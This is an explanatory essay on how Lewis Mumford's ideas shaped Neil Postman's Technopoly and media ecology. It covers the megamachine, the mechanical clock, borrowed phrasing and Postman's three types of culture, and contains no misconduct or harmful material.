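# Lewis Mumford's influence on Neil Postman's "Technopoly" and on media ecology

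## Who were Mumford and Postman, and what did each argue about technology?

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American writer on cities, architecture and the history of machines. Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American professor of education and communication, best known for his criticism of television and for *Technopoly* (1992), a book about what happens to a culture when technology becomes its highest authority. Postman also named media ecology, the study of media as environments that shape how people perceive, think and live together. Mumford wrote most of his books before the field had that name, but media ecologists count him among their sources. In *A Media Ecology Review*, a survey of the field, Strate (2004) points to four books by Postman that show Mumford's influence, the latest of which is *Technopoly*.

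### Technics and its three phases

Mumford had no degree, and tuberculosis ended his studies at City College of New York, according to Halton's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford*. He wrote architectural criticism for The New Yorker for over thirty years, helped found the Regional Planning Association of America in 1923, and preferred to call himself a writer rather than a historian or a philosopher. He approached machines through his work on buildings and towns, and he tended to ask what kind of life went on around them.

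Mumford called his subject "technics", which covers tools and machines together with the skills, habits and aims that go with them. The technics of a weaving mill, for example, includes the power loom, the factory bell, the owner's wish for more cloth per hour and the weaver's lost craft.

Mumford built his first large history of machines, *Technics and Civilization* (1934), on this idea. Almost no general surveys of humanity's technical development existed at the time, as Antoine Picon notes in his preface to the French edition, *Technique et civilisation* (1934). Historians of technology often credit the book with founding their discipline, though Lybeck (2010), in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford*, stresses how critical Mumford was of technology.

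Mumford divided the last thousand years into three overlapping phases, each forming what he called a technological complex. The P2P Foundation's *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology* reproduces his explanation that each phase starts in particular regions, relies on particular raw materials, and has its own way of generating energy and its own forms of production. He named the first phase himself and took the other two names from Patrick Geddes, a Scottish biologist and town planner.

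- **Eotechnic**, roughly 1000 to 1750: water and wood. This is the age of watermills, windmills and sailing ships, and also of the mechanical clock, which Mumford ranked above the steam engine as the key machine of industrial life.
- **Paleotechnic**, roughly 1700 to 1900: coal and iron. Mumford saw it as a relapse into barbarism, with mines, slums and workers who sold their labour as a commodity.
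- **Neotechnic**, from about 1900: electricity and alloys. An electric motor on each machine meant that a workshop no longer had to crowd around one steam engine, so a small plant could hope to compete with a large one.

In 1934, Mumford placed his hopes in the third phase. If much of the misery of industrial life came from coal, iron and the businesses built on them, a society with cleaner, smaller-scale technology could leave much of it behind, though it would still have to choose to. Mumford blamed moral, economic and political choices for the state of industrial society more than he blamed machines.

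### The megamachine

Three decades later, Mumford moved the origin of the machine back by about four thousand years. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he argued that the first great machine was a workforce. He used the term "megamachine" for a large, centrally commanded organisation that uses people as its parts.

Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, supposed that kingship arose when a hunting chief who lived on tribute joined forces with the keepers of an important shrine. The chief had armed men, but he thought force alone could not get a whole society to work for ends far beyond the village. For that, the ruler needed the authority of a god. Once people took the king for a god, or for a god's agent, they could not dispute his orders.

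Priests supplied the knowledge by watching the stars, keeping the calendar and the records, and reading omens for the king. In his 1966 article *The First Megamachine*, a short account of the whole design, Mumford added that this knowledge had to stay secret. If everyone could consult and interpret the same sources, they would notice the errors and stop believing that the priests were infallible.

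A king's voice could reach only so many people, so he also needed a bureaucracy of scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses, whom Mumford called the "transmission gear". The ideal official in this system initiated nothing and passed orders down unaltered. Written orders made it possible to find out later who had failed to carry them out. At the bottom were the human parts, labourers or soldiers, each drilled for one narrow task and replaceable.

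Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. He took a definition from the nineteenth-century German engineer Franz Reuleaux, roughly a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that transmits motion and does work under human control. He argued that a drilled workforce fits this definition. Workers can change their minds, unlike mechanical parts, and Mumford more or less granted this. He wrote that the human machine was fragile and fell apart as soon as people stopped believing in the king or managed to resist him. He thought archaeologists and historians had missed this machine because it was made only of people and left no remains except the things it built.

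Mumford illustrates this with the Great Pyramid at Giza. The king orders a tomb to carry him safely into the afterlife, a purpose that concerns everyone else only because he is divine. Men who know astronomy align the sides with the true points of the compass. Overseers and taskmasters pass the architect's design down, by word of mouth and in writing, to skilled workers and a large force of farm labourers whom officials draft every three months. The builders have levers, ramps and sledges, but no wheels or pulleys.

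By Mumford's figures, the pyramid is 755 feet long on each side, the sides differ by less than eight inches, and one slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. He estimated that the workforce was a hundred thousand men, who together supplied about 10,000 horsepower, or a tenth of a horsepower each. He put the population of the Nile valley at four or five million at most. By those estimates, at least one Egyptian in fifty worked on the project, and the rest had to grow the grain that fed them.

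Later archaeology contradicts part of this picture. According to Library of Social Science, Mark Lehner highly doubts that a central bureaucracy went through the country conscripting men by force. He thinks local rulers and the heads of villages and estates sent labourers in rotation. There are also signs that workers often had their families with them, ate a more varied diet than researchers had expected and received medical care. If Lehner is right, the chain of command ran through men with authority of their own, which does not fit Mumford's idea of a transmission gear, and coercion probably mattered less than he believed. Mumford's points about scale and the division of labour still hold, as does his point about shared belief, since he had denied that force alone could have raised such an effort.

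### The modern megamachine and the bribe

Mumford held that the pattern revived wherever an army, a bureaucracy and a priesthood came under one command, and that it returned at full strength in the twentieth century. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) identified each of its parts in the United States during the Second World War. The president took the place of the king and a secret circle of scientists that of the priesthood, alongside a much larger bureaucracy, military and industrial establishment. Conscription brought back the pharaohs' compulsory levy. Nuclear reactors, space rockets and underground control centres were the new pyramids. He thought the Cold War, on which the United States spent more than fifty billion dollars a year, kept the system together because a standing threat of war unites institutions that would otherwise act separately.

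Mumford had sketched much of this in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), before he settled on the word "megamachine". It describes two kinds of technics that have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. Authoritarian technics is large, centrally directed and enormously productive, but its old weakness was that it depended on people, who sometimes disobeyed. Mumford argued that automation removes this weakness because the system's operators need fewer people who might refuse.

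Mumford's 1964 essay and his later book differ on who is in charge. In the essay, modern authoritarian technics has no king. Authority lies in the system itself, which traps even its managers and scientists. By 1970 Mumford had given the king's role to the wartime president and then, looking ahead, to a central computer. This change makes the parallel with Egypt neater, but the earlier version seems to better describe organisations in which nobody in particular gives the orders.

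Mumford also had to explain why citizens of a democracy would put up with such a system, since an American company or government department cannot have a disobedient worker mutilated or killed, as a pharaoh could. His answer was that modern technics gives people a share of its goods, an arrangement he called a "magnificent bribe". Each member of society may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged minority could hardly get before. In return, they must ask for nothing that the system does not provide and accept everything it does, in the amounts that suit the system rather than the person. In the 1970 volume he renamed this the "megatechnic bribe" and discussed it for several pages. The bribe supports what he called the myth of the machine, the belief that the machine is irresistible and, so long as nobody opposes it,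 good for everyone. People who enjoy the goods have a daily reason to believe in the machine's benefits.

Mumford accepted that the system's goods had value but objected to what people gave up for them. His argument depends on whether people must accept the whole system to get any of its goods. In a 1964 essay, he wrote that anyone who opts for the system has no further choice. Yet the essay ends with cases in which people might take some of the goods and refuse others: cities redesigned for walkers, childbirth that follows the mother's rhythm instead of the hospital's routine, and leisure spent on skilled work that mass production cannot do. If people already living in the system can make these choices, they have more freedom than he suggested. He could still make the weaker, more believable claim that refusing gets harder as the system grows.

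### How Mumford's view darkened

Mumford's views changed considerably after 1934. By 1959 he was calling *Technics and Civilization* "something of a museum piece" and admitting that he had been wrong to see faith in the machine weakening. Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, traces the change through the four-volume series that the 1934 book opened. The death of his son Geddes on the Italian front in 1944 and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 affected Mumford deeply. Only the last volume, published in 1951, came out after both events, and it still ended with some optimism. Loeb finds that optimism gone from the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, which he regards as something of a rewriting of the 1934 book.

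Mumford's theory had changed along with his mood. In 1934 he attributed the worst of industrial life to one phase, and thought a later phase might repair it. From 1964 on, he blamed a form of organisation older than the wheel, which new inventions mostly strengthened. In his later account, electricity, the great hope of the neotechnic phase, powered the megamachine's computers and communications.

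Many reviewers of the 1970 volume disliked its pessimism, and one in The New York Review of Books found the analysis "by now familiar" in a year already full of books predicting disaster. Mumford objected, with some justice, to being called a prophet of doom. He had presented the 1964 essay as a warning, not a prediction, and he ended the 1970 volume by insisting that people could walk out of the "technocratic prison" once they stopped believing in the myth.

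### Postman and media ecology

Postman came to the study of technology through English education. In the 1950s he studied language and communication under Louis Forsdale as a doctoral student at Teachers College, Columbia University. Forsdale often invited Marshall McLuhan from Toronto to lecture. McLuhan was a Canadian literary scholar who became famous in the 1960s for the phrase "the medium is the message", meaning that a medium changes how people think, perceive and organise their lives, whatever its content. Postman was writing about McLuhan's relevance for English teachers as early as 1961, three years before McLuhan published his best-known book, *Understanding Media*.

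He combined McLuhan's idea with one from linguistics. In *Teaching as a Subversive Activity* (1969), he and Charles Weingartner, a classmate from Teachers College, argued that language shapes what people express as well as conveying it, and that what people can perceive and learn depends on the language they use. If media are languages too, then changing the medium changes what a student can learn. Strate sees here a lasting difference between McLuhan, who wrote mainly about the senses and contrasted hearing with sight, and Postman, who wrote about words and symbols. Postman also edited *ETC.*, the journal of general semantics, for ten years from 1976. General semantics is a school of thought concerned with how words shape and mislead thinking.

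Postman introduced the term "media ecology" publicly in a 1968 address to the National Council of Teachers of English, published in 1970. He defined it as "the study of media as environments". He told the audience, "I am not inventing it. I am only naming it," which allows that earlier writers may have practised it under other names.

Postman defined an environment as a complex message system that imposes certain ways of thinking, feeling and behaving on people, in a passage reprinted in the Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?* A courtroom, for example, assigns roles to everyone present and lays down, openly and formally, what each may do. Postman argued that books, radio, film and television do something similar but informally, and that people overlook it because they assume they are dealing with a mere machine. The media ecologist's job is to make these hidden rules explicit.

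In the same address he proposed media ecology as a replacement for high-school English. Schools did not take up the idea, but New York University approved a doctoral programme in the subject soon afterwards. Postman then became more critical of the new media. In 1969 he had wanted schools to adapt to the electronic age, but in *Teaching as a Conserving Activity* (1979) he wanted them to resist television by preserving the habits of print. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) he argued that a culture of images trivialises news, politics, religion and education.

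In *Technopoly*, Postman extended his criticism from television to technology in general. He argued that technology is a friend, because it makes life easier, cleaner and longer, but also an enemy, because its uncontrolled growth leaves "a culture without a moral foundation". He held that every new technology takes something away as well as giving something, and that once a culture adopts one, its design largely determines how people will use it. He thought the danger was greatest in a technopoly, the last of his three types of culture, and he had the United States in mind. In a technopoly, technology has become the source of authority, and the beliefs that might have limited it have lost their force.

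## Where does Postman cite Mumford, and what did he do with the clock?

The index of *Technopoly* has six page references for Mumford. Postman quotes him on only one of those pages, the one about the clock.

| Page | What Postman does with Mumford |
|---|---|
| xii | Names him first among earlier authors who argued that technology can be an enemy, with Jacques Ellul, Herbert Read, Arnold Gehlen and Ivan Illich |
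| 15 | Quotes him on the mechanical clock |
| 22 | Lists his three ages among other writers' ways of dividing up history |
| 25 | Mentions his view that building the pyramids took a megamachine |
| 153 | Counts him among writers whose work is not science |
| 156 | Counts him among social researchers whose stories shaped how people see themselves |

The bibliography of *Technopoly* lists one book by Mumford, *Technics and Civilization*, in a 1963 edition. A note to page 15 cites the same book for Mumford's position on the clock but gives no page number. The clock is the only subject on which Postman both quotes Mumford and cites him in a note.

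Postman had been more generous to Mumford in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), where he called him "one of our great noticers" and *Technics and Civilization* a "great book", again while discussing clocks. Strate also sees Mumford's influence in other books by Postman, which may or may not cite him.

### Mumford's argument about the clock

Mumford wrote that people "had become mechanical before they perfected complicated machines", in a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Mumford* (2017) reproduces. He thought the machine had been developing in western Europe for at least seven centuries before the industrial revolution. In his account, a will to order appeared in the monastery, the army and the counting-house before it reached the factory, and industry could not spread widely until people's wishes, habits and goals had changed.

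The clock originated in monasteries because monks lived by a timetable. Benedict of Nursia prescribed set hours of prayer, and in the seventh century a papal bull ordered monasteries to ring their bells seven times a day, as Henderson explains in *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine*. The monks needed a way to know when to ring them, and Mumford called the clock "an almost inevitable product of this life".

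In his chapter on monasteries and clocks, available in Serbian as *Manastir i sat*, Mumford treats the legend that monks invented the mechanical clock as true in its implications even if its facts are wrong. He allows that the clock may have appeared only when thirteenth-century towns demanded an orderly life, but he argues that regulating time had by then become almost second nature to monks. His case depends on the monks having this habit, so it would hold even if a town craftsman built the first clock.

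Townspeople could hear a mechanical clock strike in any season, whereas clouds made a sundial useless and a winter night could freeze a water clock. Knox, in *Time*, quotes Mumford as saying that the regular bells brought "a new regularity into the life of the workman and the merchant".

Mumford then described the clock as a machine whose product is seconds and minutes, much as a mill's product is cloth. In the passage, quoted by Gentile Rabbi (2021), he pointed out that little in ordinary experience resembles this product. Days lengthen and shorten through the year, and a short journey east or west changes the solar time. Mechanical time is even more foreign to the body's own rhythms, such as the pulse and breathing. Mumford argued that by separating time from events like these, the clock helped people believe in an independent world of measurable sequences, which he called the special world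 of science.

First Things' *What Hath the Clock Wrought?* quotes Mumford's example of how this belief affected everyday life. On a winter evening, people who think of the day as an abstract span of hours no longer go to bed when the chickens do. They invent wicks, chimneys, gaslights and electric lamps to use the hours after dark. Time becomes a kind of container that people can divide, fill, and even enlarge with labour-saving devices.

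This is why Mumford called the clock, not the steam engine, the "key machine" of the industrial age, a line that Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Chronometer* uses as its epigraph. A factory can replace steam with water or electricity, but its owner still needs the workers to arrive together.

### Postman's three versions

The German sociologist Georg Simmel linked clocks to modern life around 1900, before Mumford did, and Karl Marx, Max Weber and Werner Sombart had also written about clocks. Postman could have found the general idea in any of them, but his wording ties him to Mumford.

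In 1985, Postman used the clock to explain his claim that a medium is a metaphor, meaning that it suggests what the world is like without stating it. He quoted Mumford's sentence about seconds and minutes and paraphrased the rest closely. He wrote that the clock made people into time-keepers, then time-savers and now time-servers. Mumford's sequence went from time-keeping to "time-serving and time-accounting and time-rationing", and he added that eternity gradually ceased to be the measure of human actions. Both lines appear in Living Together Somehow's essay on acceleration and time, *From the cosmic plenitude of entropy and negentropy to just-in-time.... disintegration?*

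Postman left out Mumford's phrase about the special world of science and applied the argument to religion. He suggested that the clock may have done more to weaken belief in God's authority than anything the Enlightenment philosophers wrote, and that Moses should perhaps have included a commandment against mechanical representations of time.

Postman returned to the clock in a 1990 speech about computers and information. Robin (2009) quotes the passage in *Capitalism and the Clock*. Postman said the monks did not realise that a clock can synchronise and control people as well as keep track of the hours. By the middle of the fourteenth century, he said, it had spread from the monastery to the world of work and trade. It made possible "regular production, regular working hours, and a standardized product", and without it capitalism "would have been quite impossible". The passage does not mention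 Mumford.

Two years later, Postman used nearly the same passage in *Technopoly*, this time with Mumford's name and the note. The resemblances to *Technics and Civilization* are easiest to see with the texts side by side.

| Mumford (1934) | Postman | How Postman credits it |
|---|---|---|
| "helped create the belief in an independent world of mathematically measurable sequences" | "nourishes the belief in an independent world of mathematically measurable sequences" (1985) | Just after a quotation from Mumford, but outside quotation marks |
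| "the measure and focus of human actions" | "the measure and focus of human events" (1985) | "as Mumford points out", without quotation marks |
| "a new regularity into the life of the workman and the merchant" | "a new and precise regularity to the life of the workman and the merchant" (1990, 1992) | No credit at the sentence |
| "synchronizing the actions of men" | "synchronizing and controlling the actions of men" (1990, 1992) | No credit at the sentence |

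The last two rows are documented borrowings, though Postman did not mark them as such. In the last row, the first halves of the two sentences are also similar, since both men say that the clock does more than keep track of the hours. Knox, Deutsche Nationalbibliothek and Droel, in *Time and Materials*, all quote Mumford's sentence identically, so a misquotation is unlikely to explain the match.

In *Technopoly*, Postman quotes a sentence about regular production, regular working hours and a standardised product, and attributes it to Mumford. He had used the same sentence in a 1990 speech without crediting anyone. He may have left out the credit in the speech and restored it in the book, or he may have attached Mumford's name to his own summary of Mumford. His note gives only the title of a long book, so it does not show which.

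Either way, a reader of page 14 would think the line about synchronising was Postman's own. This looks more like loose note-taking than concealment, since Mumford's name and the note follow almost immediately.

### Did the monks know what they were doing?

Postman changed the meaning of Mumford's sentence by adding "controlling". People can synchronise their actions by agreement, as singers in a choir do, but control implies that somebody is in charge. The word suits *Technopoly*, where Postman has just argued that new technologies give some groups power over others.

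Mumford used the monastery to argue that a culture was ready for the clock before the clock arrived, but Postman used it to argue that nobody can foresee where a technology will lead. In Postman's telling, men who wanted to serve God more rigorously invented the clock, but it ended up being most useful to men who wanted to make money. He called this a paradox and a surprise.

The two accounts overlap, since Postman knew that the monks wanted regularity and Mumford thought that the clock changed people once they had it. But they suggest different outcomes if a clock reached a society with no taste for timetables. People there might treat it as a curiosity on Mumford's account, while on Postman's it should start to reorganise their lives anyway, because he held that a technology "plays out its hand" once a culture admits it.

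A reader who commented on Robin's post objected to Postman's version, arguing that synchronising and controlling people was the monks' aim. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel's work supports this objection. According to First Things' *Monastic time*, Zerubavel notes that the Benedictines deliberately broke with the rhythms of the society around them. They went to bed early, rose long before sunrise and built a separate order of time for their communities, so they almost certainly knew that bells coordinate behaviour.

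So Postman was wrong, as he put it, about what the monks failed to see, but a narrower claim holds. The monks used the clock to keep a common timetable for prayer, in communities that had accepted a religious rule, and they had no obvious reason to expect that merchants and employers would one day use it to organise paid work.

Even so, the contrast between God and money is probably too sharp. Mumford reports that the historian G. G. Coulton agreed with Sombart that the Benedictines, a great working order, were perhaps the original founders of modern capitalism. If they were right, the monks' way of life already had something in common with the merchant's. Mumford also observed, in a passage that Knox quotes, that Protestant preachers such as Richard Baxter treated wasted time as one of the worst sins. Baxter preached in the seventeenth century, long after the clock had reached the towns,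 so preachers were still helping to enforce clock time when, on Postman's account, religion should have been losing ground to it.

The clock also fits poorly into Postman's own classification of cultures. On page 23 of *Technopoly* he lists it among the tools that served religion in a tool-using culture. Four pages later he uses it as his example of a tool that loosened the Church's authority. He admits that the definition of a tool-using culture "lacks precision", and the clock is a case in point because the same machine could support a belief system in one century and weaken it in another.

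Postman then traces modern technocracy to three inventions from medieval Europe: the mechanical clock, the printing press and the telescope. He ranks the telescope first. He argues that the clock gave people a new idea of time, but the telescope made astronomy precise enough to destroy the belief that the Earth was the centre of creation and humanity God's special concern. Mumford had grouped the clock with the printing press and the blast furnace. The lists differ because Mumford wanted to explain the origins of industrial life, while Postman wanted to explain how Europeans lost a shared source of moral authority.

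### How well does the history hold up?

Postman states without qualification that the clock originated in the Benedictine monasteries of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Mumford made no claim this firm, but earlier readers of Mumford had also dropped his caution. A review of *Technics and Civilization* in the Virginia Quarterly Review begins the story in a tenth-century monastery, where a sense of order led theologians to seize on the mechanical clock.

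Droel's article gives the towns a larger part. It dates a public mechanical clock in Belgium to 1188 and says more places followed in the 1200s as merchants demanded more precision. The 1188 date may be too early, because medieval writers used the word *horologium* for sundials and water clocks as well as mechanical ones, and it is often hard to tell which kind a document describes. But if towns had public clocks in the thirteenth century, the account in which monks invented the machine and merchants later took it over becomes doubtful. The monks have a much stronger claim to the timetable and the bells than to the mechanical clock.

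Postman's second piece of evidence is a 1370 order in which, he writes, King Charles V told Parisians to run their homes, trade and workshops by the hourly bells of the Royal Palace clock. Churches had to follow the bells too, regardless of their traditional hours of prayer. Postman says people sometimes use this order to date the clock's change from a religious instrument to a commercial one.

Postman gives no source for Charles's order to the churches of Paris, and Droel says only that the city had a well-designed modern clock by 1370. Even if Charles gave the order as Postman describes it, it cannot mark the beginning of the change, since Postman himself says the clock had moved outside the monastery by the middle of the fourteenth century. The order is also odd evidence for the power of a machine. The clock made it practical, but the churches changed their hours because a king told them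 to.

Postman's boldest claim is that capitalism would have been "quite impossible" without the clock. Droel's account suggests a problem with this, because if merchants demanded better clocks, there must already have been merchants. The claim is false if capitalism means trading for profit, lending money and forming business partnerships, since people did all of these before towns had mechanical clocks.

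The claim is more plausible for factories. The historian E. P. Thompson argued in 1967 that introducing clocks into English factories changed how people worked and felt about time, which led them to accept being paid for measured hours. David Landes and other later historians describe a self-reinforcing process in which better technology made timekeeping more accurate, which in turn raised productivity and made efficient transport networks easier to run. This is good evidence that clocks mattered a great deal to industrial capitalism, but it does not show that employers could have found no substitute, such as bells rung by a watchman with an hourglass.

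A stricter test would compare towns that installed public clocks early with similar towns that installed them late. It would have to control for earlier wealth, because rich towns could afford clocks sooner, and the growth that made them rich might otherwise be attributed to the clocks.

### Mumford as a storyteller

Postman might have replied that this kind of test misses the point. In a later chapter of *Technopoly*, he denies that Mumford, Freud, Marx, Weber or Margaret Mead was doing science. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that experiments must be able to refute a scientific theory. He calls these writers social researchers and regards them as storytellers, whose interpretations "cannot be proved or disproved". Readers, in his view, judge their stories by the power of the language, the depth of the explanations, the relevance of the examples and the credibility of the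 themes.

Postman meant this as praise. He argues that nineteenth-century novelists supplied most of the powerful images through which people understood their culture, and that social researchers took over this role in the twentieth. He lists Mumford among these researchers, along with McLuhan, Thorstein Veblen and John Dewey. He thought they wrote for moral purposes and retold old truths that people needed to hear again, without ever discovering anything. That is a fair description of much of Mumford's work and of *Technopoly*.

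It could also protect the clock story from criticism. Postman shows how in his discussion of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which about 65 percent of subjects obeyed orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Postman argues that the Danes who defied the Nazi occupation and helped nine thousand Jews escape to Sweden do not refute Milgram, because Milgram had not established a law of human nature. By the same reasoning, a town that grew rich without a clock would not refute Mumford.

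But by Postman's own account, facts constrain some stories. He compares the novelist D. H. Lawrence with Alfred Kinsey, who interviewed thousands of women about their sexual lives. Both told stories, he says, but Lawrence was bound only by his imagination, while Kinsey had to work with the answers the women gave him. Postman calls Kinsey's kind of story a documentary. Mumford's history of the clock is one too, since it had to fit what monks, merchants and clockmakers had done. If readers should judge a story partly by its examples, a false example ought to count against it.

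The idea of storytelling protects some of these claims more than others. Mumford's view that mechanical time is foreign to the human body is an interpretation that no document could settle, while whether Charles V gave his order in 1370 is a question of fact. The word "impossible" makes the claim about capitalism apply to every capitalist economy, so one that managed without mechanical clocks would refute it, even though the claim looks like an interpretation. Postman could have avoided the problem by saying that the clock made factory discipline much easier to impose, which is closer to what the evidence supports and would have served his argument nearly as well.

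## How much of Mumford's three ages, megamachine and view of ideology is in "Technopoly"?

Outside his discussion of the clock, Postman mentions Mumford only in passing, even where the two cover the same ground. In the second chapter of *Technopoly*, before sorting cultures into three types, he lists ways other writers have divided history by its technology, including the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, Mumford's three phases, the three stages of the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, and Walter Ong's oral, handwritten, printed and electronic cultures. Postman then says he needs "still another taxonomy". Ortega also counted three stages, so Postman's use of three types is not evidence that he borrowed from Mumford.

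### Three types of culture beside three phases of machinery

In a tool-using culture, people make tools to solve urgent physical problems or to serve religion, art and politics. Postman thinks all cultures were tool-using until the seventeenth century. A culture could have many tools and still be of this type. Medieval Europe had paper mills, spectacles and a cathedral spire 466 feet high, but theology governed what people could do with their tools. His clearest examples of this control are weapons. A samurai's code set out when, where and how he could use each of his two swords, and in the twelfth century Pope Innocent II banned the use of the crossbow against Christians.

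In a technocracy, tools compete with tradition and religion for authority. Postman calls Francis Bacon the first man of the technocratic age because Bacon valued science for the inventions it could produce. But he says the first true technocracy began in England more than a century after Bacon's death, with either James Watt's steam engine in 1765 or Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. Older beliefs survived alongside the machines. Mark Twain, for instance, lost a lot of money on new inventions but also wrote books praising family, region and the wisdom of the old.

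In a technopoly those older beliefs lose their force, although nobody bans them. People redefine religion, family, truth and privacy to suit technology, until the alternatives become "invisible and therefore irrelevant". Postman admits that any starting date for technopoly is arbitrary and chooses the autumn of 1910, when a federal commission was hearing a request from railroads in the north-eastern United States to raise freight rates to cover higher wages. Louis Brandeis, opposing the request, called engineers and managers who testified that the railroads could pay the wages and still cut costs by using Frederick Taylor's "scientific management". The commission refused the rate increase, mostly because it thought the railroads were already making enough money, but the hearings made Taylor's system nationally known.

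Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* the next year, and Postman finds in it technopoly's assumptions that efficiency is the main goal of work and thought, that calculation is better than human judgment, and that anything people cannot measure either does not exist or has no value. Taylor meant his system only for industry, but Postman thought Americans had since extended its assumptions to the whole of life. In 1992 he considered the United States the only technopoly.

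| Postman's type | Starting point | Tools and beliefs | Mumford's nearest phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using culture | All cultures before the seventeenth century | Beliefs direct and limit tools | Eotechnic, from about 1000 |
| Technocracy | England, about 1765 | Tools and beliefs compete | Paleotechnic, from about 1700 |
| Technopoly | United States, about 1910 | Beliefs have stopped limiting tools | Neotechnic, from about 1900 |

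The dates in the last row nearly match, but Mumford hoped in 1934 that electricity would help people undo the damage of coal and iron, while Postman considers the last of his three types the worst. The similar dates are weak evidence that Postman borrowed from Mumford, since many historians put one break at steam power and another around 1900.

Mumford and Postman also classified societies by different criteria. Mumford looked at a society's materials, its sources of power and the way of life that went with them, while Postman looked at whether beliefs or tools had final authority. These criteria can give very different results for the same people, such as the fundamentalists who opposed the teaching of evolution at the Scopes trial in 1925. As Postman points out, they had cars, electricity and radio, so they were neotechnic in their equipment. But they wanted Genesis to be the authority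 on where life came from, which in Postman's terms made them defenders of an older order.

Mumford and Postman differ in a similar way over the seventeenth century. Henderson, in *The Eotechnic Phase*, quotes Mumford as saying that the eotechnic phase reached its technological climax then, with an experimental science built on mathematics, accurate timing and exact measurement. Postman also describes a "passion for exactitude", which he dates from the late sixteenth century, but he focuses on the damage that the telescope then did to religious belief.

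Mumford and Postman both treat a tool as part of a larger whole. The P2P Foundation's *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology from Eotechnic to Paleotechnic* reproduces a passage in which Mumford says that one component is usually enough to reveal "a whole series of relationships" in the complex around it. A historian who finds a coal-fired mill, for example, can expect to find mines, miners and some way of moving coal. Postman compares introducing a technology to adding caterpillars to a habitat or removing them, because everything else has to adjust. He says that after the printing press there was a different Europe, not just the old one with a press in it. Postman's claim is stronger because it makes the machine the cause of the change, whereas Mumford's helps a historian infer what a society was like from its machines.

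### The pyramids

Postman mentions the megamachine once, in brackets. To show that tool-using cultures could be fine engineers, he lists their achievements, adding Stonehenge and the pyramids, and notes that Mumford "insisted" the pyramids were the work of the first megamachine. He does not explain the word or give a source for it, and the one book by Mumford in his bibliography predates the term. So Postman knew something of Mumford's later work, possibly at second hand, since on the same page he quotes the historian Lynn White from someone else's book.

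White said that the Middle Ages produced the first complex civilisation to run mainly on non-human power instead of the labour of slaves. This implies that earlier civilisations, including the one that built the pyramids, ran mainly on human labour, which is what Mumford meant by a megamachine. Postman cites both men to illustrate human ingenuity but does not discuss the labourers.

He then makes a claim that Mumford's Egypt seems to contradict. A shared theology or metaphysics, he writes, gives order and meaning to life, which makes it "almost impossible for technics to subordinate people to its own needs". (The word "technics" may be a trace of Mumford, though Postman has also just credited Oswald Spengler with an "Age of Machine Technics".)

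Mumford thought religion made the subordination possible. In his 1966 article, he called theological and magical beliefs "essential" to the working of the first human machines. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), he doubted that anyone would have undertaken such works for a worldly purpose, since only awe before a god could inspire so much effort. He also described what these works took from the rest of the country. One prince of the Fourth Dynasty gave the income of twelve towns to the upkeep of his tomb. In a provincial cemetery of the pyramid-building period, the graves held very few goods, all of the poorest workmanship, because the royal residence had drawn away the country's talent.

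Mumford and Postman both believed that religion gave people's lives meaning. Mumford allowed that even the humblest labourer in the new cities of Mesopotamia could take pride in their temples. But they disagreed about whether meaning protects people from becoming parts of a machine. Postman thought it usually did, while Mumford thought that in Egypt it was why people agreed to serve.

Postman could answer that he wrote "almost", a word he says is important. He also concedes that the category is imprecise and gives exceptions. The stirrup made it possible to fight on horseback, which raised the power of knights and changed feudal society. Saint Bernard tried to close the mills where prostitutes met their customers, but failed because the economy depended on the mills. In both cases, belief failed to control a tool. On Mumford's account, belief never lost control of the pyramids, so these exceptions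 do not cover them.

A better defence of Postman's sentence rests on the words "its own needs". The labourers at Giza served the needs of a god-king, and the ramps and sledges had no needs, so on this reading the sentence is correct. But the distinction would have made little difference to the labourers, and Mumford would probably have rejected it, since he counted the king and his officials as part of the machine. Lehner's evidence that villages sent workers in rotation helps Postman somewhat more, because it suggests less coercion than Mumford supposed.

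The example of Egypt also makes it harder to say what is wrong with a technopoly. Postman calls technopoly "totalitarian technocracy" because no rival belief can check it, but Mumford's Egypt was just as total by that test. Authorities really compete only in a technocracy, which Postman credits with public education, trade unions, public libraries and wider political and religious freedom. His complaint about technopoly therefore has to be that its one authority has no moral purpose, and he does say that technopoly lacks a "moral center". He never claims that tool-using cultures were kind, and he notes that most people in old Europe were poor and powerless peasants. Still, if Mumford was right about Egypt, a culture can have a sacred purpose at its centre and wear people out in serving it.

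### One myth or many biases

Postman's theory of ideology starts from single tools. He argues that every tool has an ideological bias, a tendency to make people see and value some things over others. His first example is marking students' work, a practice he traces to William Farish, a tutor at Cambridge, in 1792. Once people accept that a number can express the quality of a thought, he argues, they can accept numbers for mercy, beauty or sanity. He calls this peculiar rather than stupid or dangerous, and finds it more peculiar that hardly anyone notices.

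Mumford's myth of the machine is a single belief in the power and goodness of the whole system, which people can give up if they find out it is false. The biases Postman describes are harder to escape. A teacher may see what is wrong with grading and still have to give an essay a B-plus, because the form accepts only a grade.

The closer match to Mumford's myth is what Postman calls the "Technopoly story", with its promise of unlimited progress and technology without drawbacks. Both men also thought such beliefs deceive the people who profit from them. Mumford wrote that the myth still enthralls "both the controllers and the mass victims of the megamachine". Postman writes that people who lose by a new technology come to mistake its masters' specialised knowledge for wisdom, and that the masters come to make the same mistake. He draws the point from Plato's story of Thamus, an Egyptian king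 who warned the inventor of writing that it would give people the appearance of wisdom without the reality.

"Technopoly" has an equally close parallel to Mumford's bribe. Postman argues that technology gave Americans so much comfort, speed, hygiene and abundance that they saw no reason to look elsewhere for fulfilment. They had penicillin in place of prayer and television in place of reading. But he leaves out Mumford's condition that people get these goods only if they accept whatever the system supplies. Postman cites nobody for this argument and calls the reasons for technopoly's rise "well known", so the parallel counts only as a resemblance.

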